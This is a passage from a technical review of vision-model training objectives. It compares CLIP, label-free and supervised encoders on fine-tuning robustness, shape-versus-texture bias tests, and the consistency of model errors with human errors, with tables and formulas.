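The experiments above mostly used ImageNet's full training set, but few real projects have a million labels. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues compared encoders trained with different objectives. They froze each encoder and fitted a new classifier on between about one thousand and thirty thousand labelled images. The table shows accuracy (%) for ViT-B encoders, averaged over three training-set sizes. MSN is a label-free method that, like DINO, matches different views of an image without negatives. iWildCam contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and Camelyon17 is the set of tissue scans.

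| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet shifts | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 67.9 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, new classifier | 50.8 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| MSN | 61.4 | 22.8 | 19.7 | 78.8 |
| DINO | 56.7 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |
| Supervised, ImageNet | – | – | 18.6 | 83.2 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | – | – | 16.9 | 81.1 |

On ImageNet, fitting a new classifier to a few labelled images per class made CLIP less accurate than using it zero-shot. Its accuracy under distribution shift halved, and its ordinary accuracy fell too. On tissue scans, using the labels is better, because zero-shot CLIP is close to chance on the two classes.

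No training objective is best on every dataset. CLIP leads on the ImageNet shifts and DINO leads on tissue images, while the best encoders on iWildCam are too close to rank. On tissue images, a supervised encoder beats both CLIP and MSN, so whether an encoder was trained with labels or captions does not predict its rank there.

Singh and colleagues also tested LP-FT, WiSE-FT and several other remedies. Only WiSE-FT with CLIP reliably improved robustness across all three datasets. On tissue, though, they set α to 1, which means no averaging under Wortsman and colleagues' formula. The gain there would come from fine-tuning CLIP, not from keeping part of the zero-shot model.

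### Do supervised encoders lose as much?

In the broadest comparison, supervised encoders lost far less accuracy than CLIP (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024, *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*). The team started with models that already had an ImageNet classifier. They fine-tuned each model on one of eight test sets of shifted ImageNet images and tested it on the other seven, repeating this for every set. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, for ViT-B/16 models.

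| Pre-training | Fine-tuned | Linear classifier only | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet, strong augmentation | +1.3 | +0.7 | +3.6 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k | −0.1 | +0.4 | +2.5 |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k, strong augmentation | −5.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| CLIP, OpenAI's data | −38.0 | −2.0 | −18.1 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B | −38.1 | −2.0 | −21.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the CLIP models were more accurate under shift than the supervised ones, but afterwards they were much less accurate. This loss also occurred when the fine-tuning data contained no drawings. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs lowered the LAION model's accuracy on sketches from 55.4% to 23.4%, while the supervised ImageNet-21k model with strong augmentation fell only from 43.2% to 39.4%.

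Much of this collapse depends on the fine-tuning recipe. With a different optimiser and a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the LAION model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The two CLIP models were still the least robust ViT-B/16s with these settings, so the ranking is more dependable than the size of the loss.

It is also unclear whether CLIP's objective is responsible. Among smaller CLIP models with zero-shot classifiers, the drop was 7.3 points after pre-training on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion. The contrastive objective was the same each time, so something about larger-scale pre-training seems to make these models more fragile under this recipe. The largest supervised dataset in the study had only 14 million images, and a supervised model trained on billions might behave the same way. Wortsman and colleagues tested a supervised ViT-H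 trained on 300 million labelled images, and weight averaging improved its accuracy under shift by 2.2 points over fine-tuning alone. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore reduced that model's robustness too, though not drastically.

Newer language-image models can also lose robustness. Under the harsher recipe, SigLIP 2 lost 25.7 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 28.7 with FLYP and 7.3 with WiSE-FT. A shortage of labels does not by itself explain FLYP's larger loss, because Goyal and colleagues found that FLYP with weight averaging beat the other methods on ImageNet with as few as four labelled images per class.

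### Label-free encoders

A label-free encoder has no classifier before adaptation, so it has no zero-shot accuracy to lose. Its published robustness already includes the effect of fitting a classifier. For example, DINOv3's 91.1% on ImageNet-R comes from a linear classifier that Siméoni and colleagues trained on ImageNet. A classifier fitted to photographs can therefore work very well on paintings if the encoder is good enough. Liu and colleagues found CLIP and DINO about equally robust after training on the same images, but they also used linear probes, so their comparison leaves out any advantage that CLIP has only in zero-shot use.

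Full fine-tuning can still damage label-free features. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on animal photographs, a MoCo encoder reached 82.2% on unfamiliar kinds of animal with a linear probe and 77.8% after fine-tuning. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) reports a more extreme case after training DINOv3 on 5,123 images to find manipulated regions. With full fine-tuning, two smaller encoders had average F1 scores of only 0.22 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect, and the largest scored 0.68. The paper suggests that full fine-tuning overwrote the pre-trained features, and that LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights, preserved them. But training was also unstable, so the low scores may partly reflect a failure to learn the task.

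Recent work on CLIP likewise tries to limit how much fine-tuning changes the representation. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) preserves the relative positions of the embeddings, and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) protects directions in the representation that correspond to recognisable concepts. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint, and *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that as it continues on ImageNet, CLIP fits ImageNet more closely but gradually gets worse on shifted images.

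## Does the objective decide whether a model relies on shape or texture?

The objective influences whether a model relies on shape or texture, but does not decide it alone. When shape and texture conflict, most supervised and contrastive networks follow texture. Changing the augmentations or the training images can shift this preference more than switching between supervised and contrastive losses. Adversarial training makes networks choose shape more often on the standard test, but strong adversarial training makes them less accurate on degraded images. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether the standard test measures what networks rely on.

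### The cue-conflict test

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the outline and the fur point to the same answer, so a correct classification doesn't reveal which of them the network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, built images in which the two disagree:

1. Choose 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle.
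2. Choose 48 texture images, three per category. For an elephant, this is a patch of skin. For a bottle, it is many bottles side by side.
3. Check that four standard networks classify all of these images correctly.
4. Combine them with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One result is a cat with the skin of an elephant.
5. Show the 1,280 combinations to people and networks, and record which of the 16 categories they choose.

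Shape bias is the share of shape decisions among all decisions that match either cue. With $n_s$ shape decisions and $n_t$ texture decisions,

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet.

The shape-bias formula excludes every image on which the model's answer matches neither cue. If a network sees 1,000 conflicting images and chooses the shape class for 117, the texture class for 484 and some other class for 399, its shape bias is 117/601, or 19.5%. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model which recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one which recognises 80% and 20%.

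A model's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues produced this effect by gradually reducing the precision of the numbers inside ResNets from 32 bits to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell while shape bias rose. On a separate test that measures shape and texture recognition independently, the networks became worse at both.

### Shape bias under each objective

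The table combines figures from two studies by Geirhos and colleagues (2018 and 2020), *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Training | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | supervised, ImageNet | 22.1 |
| Inception-V3 | supervised, ImageNet | 39.3 |
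| SimCLR, three widths | contrastive, ImageNet | 38.8–41.7 |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-H | language-image, two billion images | 60 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised, stylised ImageNet | 81 |
| ViT-22B | supervised, four billion images | 87 |
| People | – | 96 |

Most of the contrastive networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested in 2020 had the strong texture bias common in supervised ones. SimCLR had a weaker bias, with 58.3 to 61.2% texture decisions, but so did the supervised Inception-V3, with 60.7%.

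Adversarial training has a more regular effect. Among the five adversarially trained ResNet-50s in the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, shape bias increased with the strength of the training, and the most strongly trained had a higher shape bias than nearly all the other models. This is probably because adversarial training discourages a network from using fine detail, which is much of what makes a texture recognisable.

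OpenCLIP's shape bias of 60% is well above that of a standard ResNet-50, but captions may not be the cause, because OpenCLIP also has a transformer encoder and far more training images. ViT-22B, which learned from labels, scores higher than OpenCLIP. Blurring the test images also raises OpenCLIP's score without retraining. Training with language doesn't guarantee a preference for shape either. Among the chat models with image input tested in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), one scored 68.2%, while GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape biases.

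The ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 81% is the clearest evidence that training on labels does not force a network to rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced each photograph's texture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped to predict the class. The network that scored 22% had the same architecture and also learned to predict ImageNet's labels, so only the training images differed.

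### Why augmentation matters more than the loss

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. One dataset contained large letters made up of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. Hermann and colleagues concluded that the texture bias came from training on ImageNet, then varied the augmentation, objective and architecture to find out which of these affected the bias.

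Hermann and colleagues first examined random cropping, which usually cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of the image. A small piece of an elephant photograph may contain plenty of skin but almost none of the outline, so texture is the more dependable cue. When they used a fixed central crop instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and it also rose in the three other architectures they tried.

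Some other augmentations make models rely less on texture. When each was added separately to random cropping, blur raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 25.2%, colour distortion to 25.8% and noise to 30.7%. Rotating the images or masking out a square made little difference. Hermann and colleagues then combined the useful changes. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and all figures are percentages.

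| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + augmentation applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

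They had turned a texture-biased network into a shape-biased one without changing the loss or showing the network any stylised images. Using bigger crops made the largest single difference, 12.6 points.

To compare objectives, they froze each encoder's convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on ImageNet's labels. Besides SimCLR, they tested three other label-free methods. Rotation prediction trains a network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and BigBiGAN learns by generating images. Exemplar, like SimCLR, pulls together altered copies of one image and pushes apart copies of different images. The table gives percentages for ResNet-50 encoders.

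| Objective | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 7.5 | 44.7 | 14.4 |
| Supervised | 13.5 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7 | 37.7 | 31.9 |
| Rotation prediction | 14.2 | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| SimCLR | 17.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 |
| Supervised, with SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1 | 34.0 | 40.4 |

SimCLR has a higher shape bias than ordinary supervised training, but a supervised network trained with the same augmentations has an even higher one. This agrees with the matched comparison of accuracy on degraded images, where the augmentations also explained SimCLR's advantage. The control is imperfect because the supervised network also used SimCLR's long training schedule, and longer training can itself raise shape bias.

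Exemplar also suggests that augmentation affects shape bias. It is trained for much the same purpose as SimCLR, yet its shape bias is lower than the ordinary supervised network's. Its augmentations were random crops and greyscale, without the blur that SimCLR uses. The two methods also differ in other ways, and Exemplar was much less accurate on ImageNet, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference in shape bias between them.

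SimCLR's higher shape bias comes mostly from making fewer texture decisions. Compared with ordinary supervised training, its shape decisions rose by only 3.8 percentage points, while its texture decisions fell by 18.8. If texture decisions had stayed at the supervised level of 48.2%, its shape bias would have been about 26% instead of 37%. The pattern is even clearer for rotation prediction, where shape decisions hardly rose.

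Architecture had a modest effect. Replacing convolution with attention gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching ResNet-50. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%. Across 16 strong ImageNet architectures trained with the same settings, shape bias tended to rise with ImageNet accuracy.

A texture-biased network may still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional layers of networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The classifier using AlexNet's features identified the shape class of 77.9% of the cue-conflict images and the texture class of 65.6%. The one using ResNet-50's features identified shape in 66.2% and texture in 80.9%. Shape accuracy fell in later layers, so part of the bias arises close to the output. This complicates comparisons of label-free objectives,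 because the shape bias of SimCLR or Exemplar also depends on a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

### Does more shape bias bring more robustness?

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that relying on shape makes a network more robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb an object's local texture more than its outline. They reported that training ResNet-50 on both stylised and ordinary ImageNet lowered its corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, although none of the corruptions appeared in training. But the stylised images might have improved robustness for a reason other than shape bias, such as their greater variety.

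The adversarially trained networks show that shape bias alone does not make a network robust. Of the five, the one with the strongest adversarial training had the strongest shape bias but the lowest average accuracy on degraded images.

Hermann and colleagues' results on sketches are another reason for doubt. Sketches contain almost no texture, so a preference for shape should help models recognise them. Adding colour distortion raised sketch accuracy by 5.7 points and shape bias by 6.3. All the later changes together raised shape bias by another 36.4 points but sketch accuracy by only 2.4. Over the last two changes, shape bias rose from 48.7% to 62.2% while sketch accuracy fell slightly.

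Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) cite two further studies in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. One indicates that training on stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape bias, and the other that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises. A high score on the cue-conflict test is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well on unfamiliar images.

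### The challenge to the texture-bias claim

Burgert and colleagues also dispute the original finding, and raise three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues tested it:

- The texture images carry colour and pieces of outline as well as texture, so a "texture" decision may rest on something else.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background too. The texture cue then fills the whole image, while the shape cue occupies only part of it.
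- People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They propose removing one cue at a time from ordinary images and measuring how much accuracy remains. They removed texture by smoothing each image with a filter that preserves strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for global shape and a 6 by 6 grid for local shape. They tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that remained.

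| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| DeiT (supervised transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| CLIP, ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when texture was removed, but lost almost three quarters of it when the fine grid broke up local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. A modern recipe with stronger augmentation and longer training removed much of this weakness to disrupted local shape, though it still used the same architecture and labels.

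CLIP came closest to people, and Burgert and colleagues suggest that training with language is the reason. The evidence for this is weak, because the supervised DeiT is within three points of CLIP in every column and CLIP was trained on far more images.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that these losses are not comparable. Shuffling 36 pieces may simply destroy more of the information that distinguishes the classes than smoothing does. To put different alterations on one scale, they describe each image with hand-designed features and compute *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is

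$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the index is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared Gaussian blur, which removes texture, with smooth warping, which distorts shape. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

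This reply does not settle the dispute either. Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as matching their strength, so the matching alone may not explain the reversal. Blur also softens outlines, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may come from damage to shape. On one of Burgert and colleagues' measures of how well edges are preserved, where 1 means no change, blur scored 0.58 and their edge-preserving filter scored 0.86. The index also depends on the chosen features, and Jiang and colleagues fitted it to the same 800 clean photographs that serve as its baseline.

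The cue-conflict test and the removal experiments also measure different things, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A network could classify an image by its elephant skin when the outline is a cat's, yet need the outline to recognise most ordinary cats. Networks can therefore be biased towards texture when the cues conflict, even if Burgert and colleagues are right about what networks depend on.

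The features that networks rely on also vary with the task. Burgert and colleagues kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the type of training (supervised) the same, and trained networks on everyday photographs, medical images and satellite images. The networks for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy when shape was disrupted. Those for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images lost the most accuracy when texture was removed, presumably because fields and residential areas differ mainly in their surface patterns.

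### A newer test that ranks the objectives differently

Kim and colleagues argue that many of the original cue-conflict images are too hard to interpret. In a study with 88 participants, agreement about which texture an image showed was only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture in separate images. It uses ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten they recognise by texture, such as brain coral. Agreement on texture rose to 0.80 with these images.

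The benchmark scores each cue separately. If the correct class has rank $r_i$ among all of a model's predictions for image *i*, the model's sensitivity to that cue over *N* images is

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A model that ranks the correct class first on one image and fourth on another scores (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

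An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict images and 0.49, almost exactly balanced, on REFINED-BIAS. The measured effects of training objectives also depend on the benchmark. Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a baseline trained using only random crops. The adversarially trained networks had a significantly stronger shape preference on the cue-conflict images but not on REFINED-BIAS, where adversarial training increased sensitivity to neither cue. Three label-free networks (SimCLRv2, MoCo-v3 and DINO) had a significantly stronger shape preference only on REFINED-BIAS.

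On REFINED-BIAS, among larger models with a linear classifier, all three OpenCLIP and all three DINOv2 encoders relied more on shape than on texture. DINOv2 is trained without captions, so captions are not necessary for a model to rely more on shape on this test.

Kim and colleagues consider their benchmark more reliable partly because its results match what they expected of each training method. This argument is weak where the expectation itself is in doubt. For example, they assumed that adversarial training would not affect shape preference, but it might, because it tends to suppress fine detail. The comparison with label-free networks also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because those networks were trained with blur and colour distortion, unlike the baseline. Comparing them with a supervised network trained with the same augmentations, like the one Hermann and colleagues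 used, would show whether the objective causes the shift towards shape on REFINED-BIAS.

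## Do models trained differently make the same mistakes, and are they human mistakes?

Networks trained on ImageNet mostly get the same images wrong, whether their training is supervised, contrastive or adversarial. These tend to differ from the images people get wrong. Of the 52 models in model-vs-human, CLIP makes the most human-like errors, but two people still agree with each other much more than CLIP agrees with either. It is unclear how much of CLIP's result comes from its captions. Blurring the test images closes more than half of the gap between one large CLIP model and people, so part of the gap does not depend on training.

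### Counting shared errors

Two models that each classify 75% of images correctly may fail on the same quarter of the images or on different ones, and their accuracies don't reveal which. Counting how often both are right or both are wrong isn't enough either, because two accurate models will agree on most images by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced error consistency, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. If the two accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the errors are independent, the expected agreement is

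$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency compares this with the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose model A classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and model B classifies 70 correctly. The table shows four ways their errors could overlap.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Agreement | κ |
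|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 62% | 0 |
| Some overlap | 62 | 18 | 8 | 12 | 74% | 0.32 |
| Greatest possible overlap | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 90% | 0.74 |
| No overlap | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50% | −0.32 |

In the second row, the models share twice as many errors as they would by chance, which gives a κ of about 0.32. At these accuracies, κ cannot exceed 0.74, because B makes ten more errors than A.

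Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a simple interpretation for models of equal accuracy. If the second model copied the first on 30% of the images and answered the rest independently, κ would be 0.3. They also prove that κ is zero whenever one of the two models is always right, however accurate the other is. κ is therefore not very informative about a model that makes almost no errors.

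Two models that use the same strategy should make overlapping errors, so a κ near zero at moderate accuracies is evidence that their strategies differ. A high κ does not prove that their strategies are the same. As Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann point out, two sorting programs can produce identical lists by different steps.

### The same errors under different objectives

The first comparison covered 16 supervised convolutional networks. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, although they differ in design and depth. Geirhos and colleagues then added eight contrastive networks and tested them on silhouettes, edge drawings and images with conflicting shape and texture. The errors of a contrastive and a supervised network overlapped as much as those of two supervised or two contrastive networks.

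The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues extended this to more kinds of training. Supervised, contrastive and adversarially trained networks and vision transformers formed one large cluster with highly consistent errors on sketches. CLIP and the SWSL models, which trained on 940 million images, were partial exceptions. The study found the first models whose errors agreed more with people's than with standard models'.

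These results understate how much the contrastive objective matters, because each contrastive encoder needed a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, and some of the shared errors may come from that classifier. The same problem affects a result on heavy noise. Geirhos and colleagues found that as noise increased, each network they examined came to give a single answer for most images. A supervised ResNet-50 chose "knife", while InsDis, MoCoV2 and the widest SimCLR network chose "clock". People spread their errors fairly evenly over the 16 categories. The researchers concluded that supervised training does not cause the networks' collapse to one answer, but the contrastive networks' classifiers had also been trained with labels.

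The collapse also shows a limit of κ. If one network answers "knife" to every image and another answers "clock", and each category has the same number of images, both are wrong on 14 of the 16 categories. Yet κ is −0.07, because networks with such low accuracy would fail together about that often by chance. The model-vs-human benchmark avoids the worst cases by leaving out conditions in which people score below 20%.

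Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, put more emphasis on the differences between models. They collected 82 models and, for most comparisons, used only those with an ImageNet accuracy of 74 to 78%. For each pair of models, they counted the test images that only one of the two classified correctly. This count was lowest when the models differed only in their random starting weights. It was progressively higher for pairs that differed in training settings, architecture and objective, and highest when one model had trained on another large dataset.

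The objective therefore affects which images a model gets wrong, and in this study it had a larger effect than architecture. The evidence for this is limited, because only two of the 82 models were trained with a different objective on the same dataset. Many of the models in the last group, including CLIP, differed in both objective and dataset.

Combining models that make different mistakes can improve accuracy. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the predictions of a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy and ALIGN, a language-image model with 75.5%, and reached 83.4%. Even adding a zero-shot CLIP model with only 63.3% accuracy raised a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.7%. CLIP did better on classes of man-made things and ResNet-50 on natural ones. The researchers suspect this is because CLIP's training images were collected separately, which fits CLIP's other strengths and weaknesses on natural shifts.

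The two groups' findings are compatible because errors can overlap far more than chance predicts and still differ enough for a combination of models to gain several points. The studies also used different images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues counted errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while the others mostly used drawings and altered images.

### The shortcut hypothesis

If networks with different objectives and architectures make mistakes on the same images, their shared training images may be the cause. Geirhos and colleagues propose that ImageNet contains shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in this dataset but not elsewhere. Any network flexible enough to learn these patterns will use them, and will then fail on the same images when the patterns are missing or misleading.

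They derived two predictions:

1. Changing the dataset should change a network's errors more than changing its architecture. Two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and the other on stylised ImageNet, should therefore have a lower κ than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 that both trained on ImageNet.
2. A ResNet-50 should share more errors with another flexible network, such as a vision transformer, than with BagNet-9, which sees only tiny patches of the image and so can't learn shortcuts that involve larger structures.

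The table shows κ between a standard ResNet-50 and each of the other networks.

| Test images | VGG-16 | ResNet-50, stylised ImageNet | ViT-S | BagNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Stylised images | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

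Both predictions hold on all five sets of images, though two of the differences are only 0.04. The first test is more convincing because it keeps the architecture the same and changes the training images. On stylised images and edge drawings, this change removes most of the overlap in errors.

Differences in accuracy could also explain part of these results, because they limit how high κ can be. A network trained on stylised images is likely to be much more accurate on stylised test images than an ordinary one, and BagNet-9 may be much less accurate than ResNet-50. Neither test varied the training objective. The hypothesis explains why supervised and contrastive networks trained on ImageNet would make similar errors, but testing it directly would require training both on a second dataset and checking whether their errors changed together.

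### Which models make human errors?

The benchmark compares models with people by computing κ between a model and each observer in each condition, such as one level of noise. It then averages κ over observers, conditions and the 17 datasets. The table shows these values alongside each model's average accuracy. The human figures come from Wolff and colleagues, and the human κ is the average agreement between one person and the others.

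| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 72 | 0.43 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | language-image, 400 million images | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101 | supervised, 14 million images | 67.2 | 0.252 |
| SWSL, ResNeXt-101 | partly supervised, 940 million images | 69.8 | 0.237 |
| Noisy Student | partly supervised, 300 million images | 82.9 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised, ImageNet | 55.9 | 0.208 |
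| SimCLR ×1 | contrastive, ImageNet | 59.6 | 0.179 |
| SimCLR ×4 | contrastive, ImageNet | 67.7 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0 | supervised, ImageNet | 54.5 | 0.178 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 1 | adversarial, ImageNet | 54.7 | 0.224 |
| ResNet-50, ε = 5 | adversarial, ImageNet | 50.1 | 0.240 |

Noisy Student is the most accurate model in the study, at 83% compared with 72% for people, but its errors are less human-like than those of a standard ResNet-50. Those accuracies would allow a κ of up to 0.69, so the difference between them doesn't by itself explain Noisy Student's κ of 0.169. It may still lower κ, because the difference can be much larger in individual conditions.

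Contrastive training can make a network more accurate without making its errors more like human errors. The widest SimCLR network is 8.1 points more accurate than the narrowest, but both have a κ of 0.179. The eight contrastive networks average 0.164, slightly below the 0.189 average of the 24 standard supervised networks. SimCLR's augmentations could be responsible, as they were for its resistance to noise, but the results for supervised networks with the same augmentations cover only accuracy.

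Strong adversarial training has the opposite effect. Between ε = 0 and ε = 5, accuracy falls by 4.4 points while κ rises from 0.178 to 0.240. Overall, the networks' accuracies did not move closer to people's, so a better match in accuracy is unlikely to explain the rise in κ. A more likely cause is that adversarial training discourages a network from using fine detail, which people can hardly see in an image shown for a fifth of a second.

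CLIP has the highest κ of the 52 models. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the amount of data alone can't explain this, since Noisy Student trained on a similar number of images and scores much lower. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images relabelled by CLIP did not make it more robust, or make its errors much more like human ones. Captions are not necessary for a fairly high κ, since the BiT-M network learned from labels and its κ is only 0.03 lower than CLIP's.

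Designing a network to resemble the brain does not guarantee a higher κ with people. In the 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues, CORnet-S, which was modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people on images with conflicting shape and texture. ResNet-50 and AlexNet, which were not modelled on it, had 0.068 and 0.080. Pairs of people averaged 0.331. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other.

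### Where greater accuracy brings more human errors

The averages combine two groups of datasets with different results. On the five datasets of sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images with conflicting shape and texture, people are more accurate than most models. Geirhos and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on these datasets almost perfectly predicts how closely its errors match human errors. The other 12 datasets include noise, low contrast, rotation and false colours. Models can exceed human accuracy on these, and the errors of the more accurate models are no closer to human errors.

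Some of this split follows from the definition of κ. Suppose people classify 90% of a set of sketches correctly. A model with 50% accuracy can't have a κ above 0.20 with them, while one with 80% accuracy can reach 0.62. The highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches the human level, and falls once the model passes it. The results on the five datasets therefore partly reflect better accuracy, and don't necessarily mean that the better models recognise sketches in a more human way.

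Li and colleagues found κ values of up to about 0.45 on LAION-C, but these can't be compared with the agreement between two people, because only one person saw each image.

### Separating data from objective

Geirhos and colleagues used a linear regression across the 52 models to estimate how κ relates to three factors: training data (ImageNet or more), architecture (transformer or convolutional network) and objective (supervised or self-supervised).

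| Predictor of κ with people | p-value |
|---|---|
| More data than ImageNet | 0.00003 |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | 0.019 |
| Self-supervised instead of supervised | 0.10 |
| Interaction of data and objective | 0.006 |

Training data affects the raw scores. Six BiT-M networks, supervised ResNets trained on 14 million images, average 0.233, compared with 0.189 for the supervised networks trained on ImageNet.

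The objective has no significant effect of its own, but the interaction suggests that its effect depends on the amount of training data. This is harder to interpret. All eight image-only contrastive networks were trained on ImageNet, so the self-supervised group must include at least one other model trained on more data, presumably CLIP. If so, the interaction may mean little more than that contrastive networks trained on ImageNet score slightly below supervised ones, while a single language-image model scores above the supervised models trained on large datasets.

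The regression explains about half of the variation in κ, and its predictions are typically off by about 0.02. An objective could change κ by that much without this analysis detecting it. The regression also had no separate category for adversarial training, although the five networks in that series show the most regular effect of an objective on κ.

### How reliable are the differences?

Two of the ResNet-50s in the study are ordinary supervised networks trained on ImageNet by different teams, yet one has a κ of 0.208 and the other 0.178. That difference of 0.03 is about half the rise from the strongest adversarial training, and as large as the gap between CLIP and the best BiT-M network. Comparing single models from different sources therefore makes it easy to mistake a difference in recipe for an effect of the objective. The adversarial result is more reliable, because its five networks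 come from one team and κ rises at every step from ε = 0 to ε = 5.

Sampling error adds to this problem. The original studies reported the models' average κ without confidence intervals, which Klein and colleagues calculated by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new sample from the images in each condition, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate κ for every model and average it as the benchmark does.
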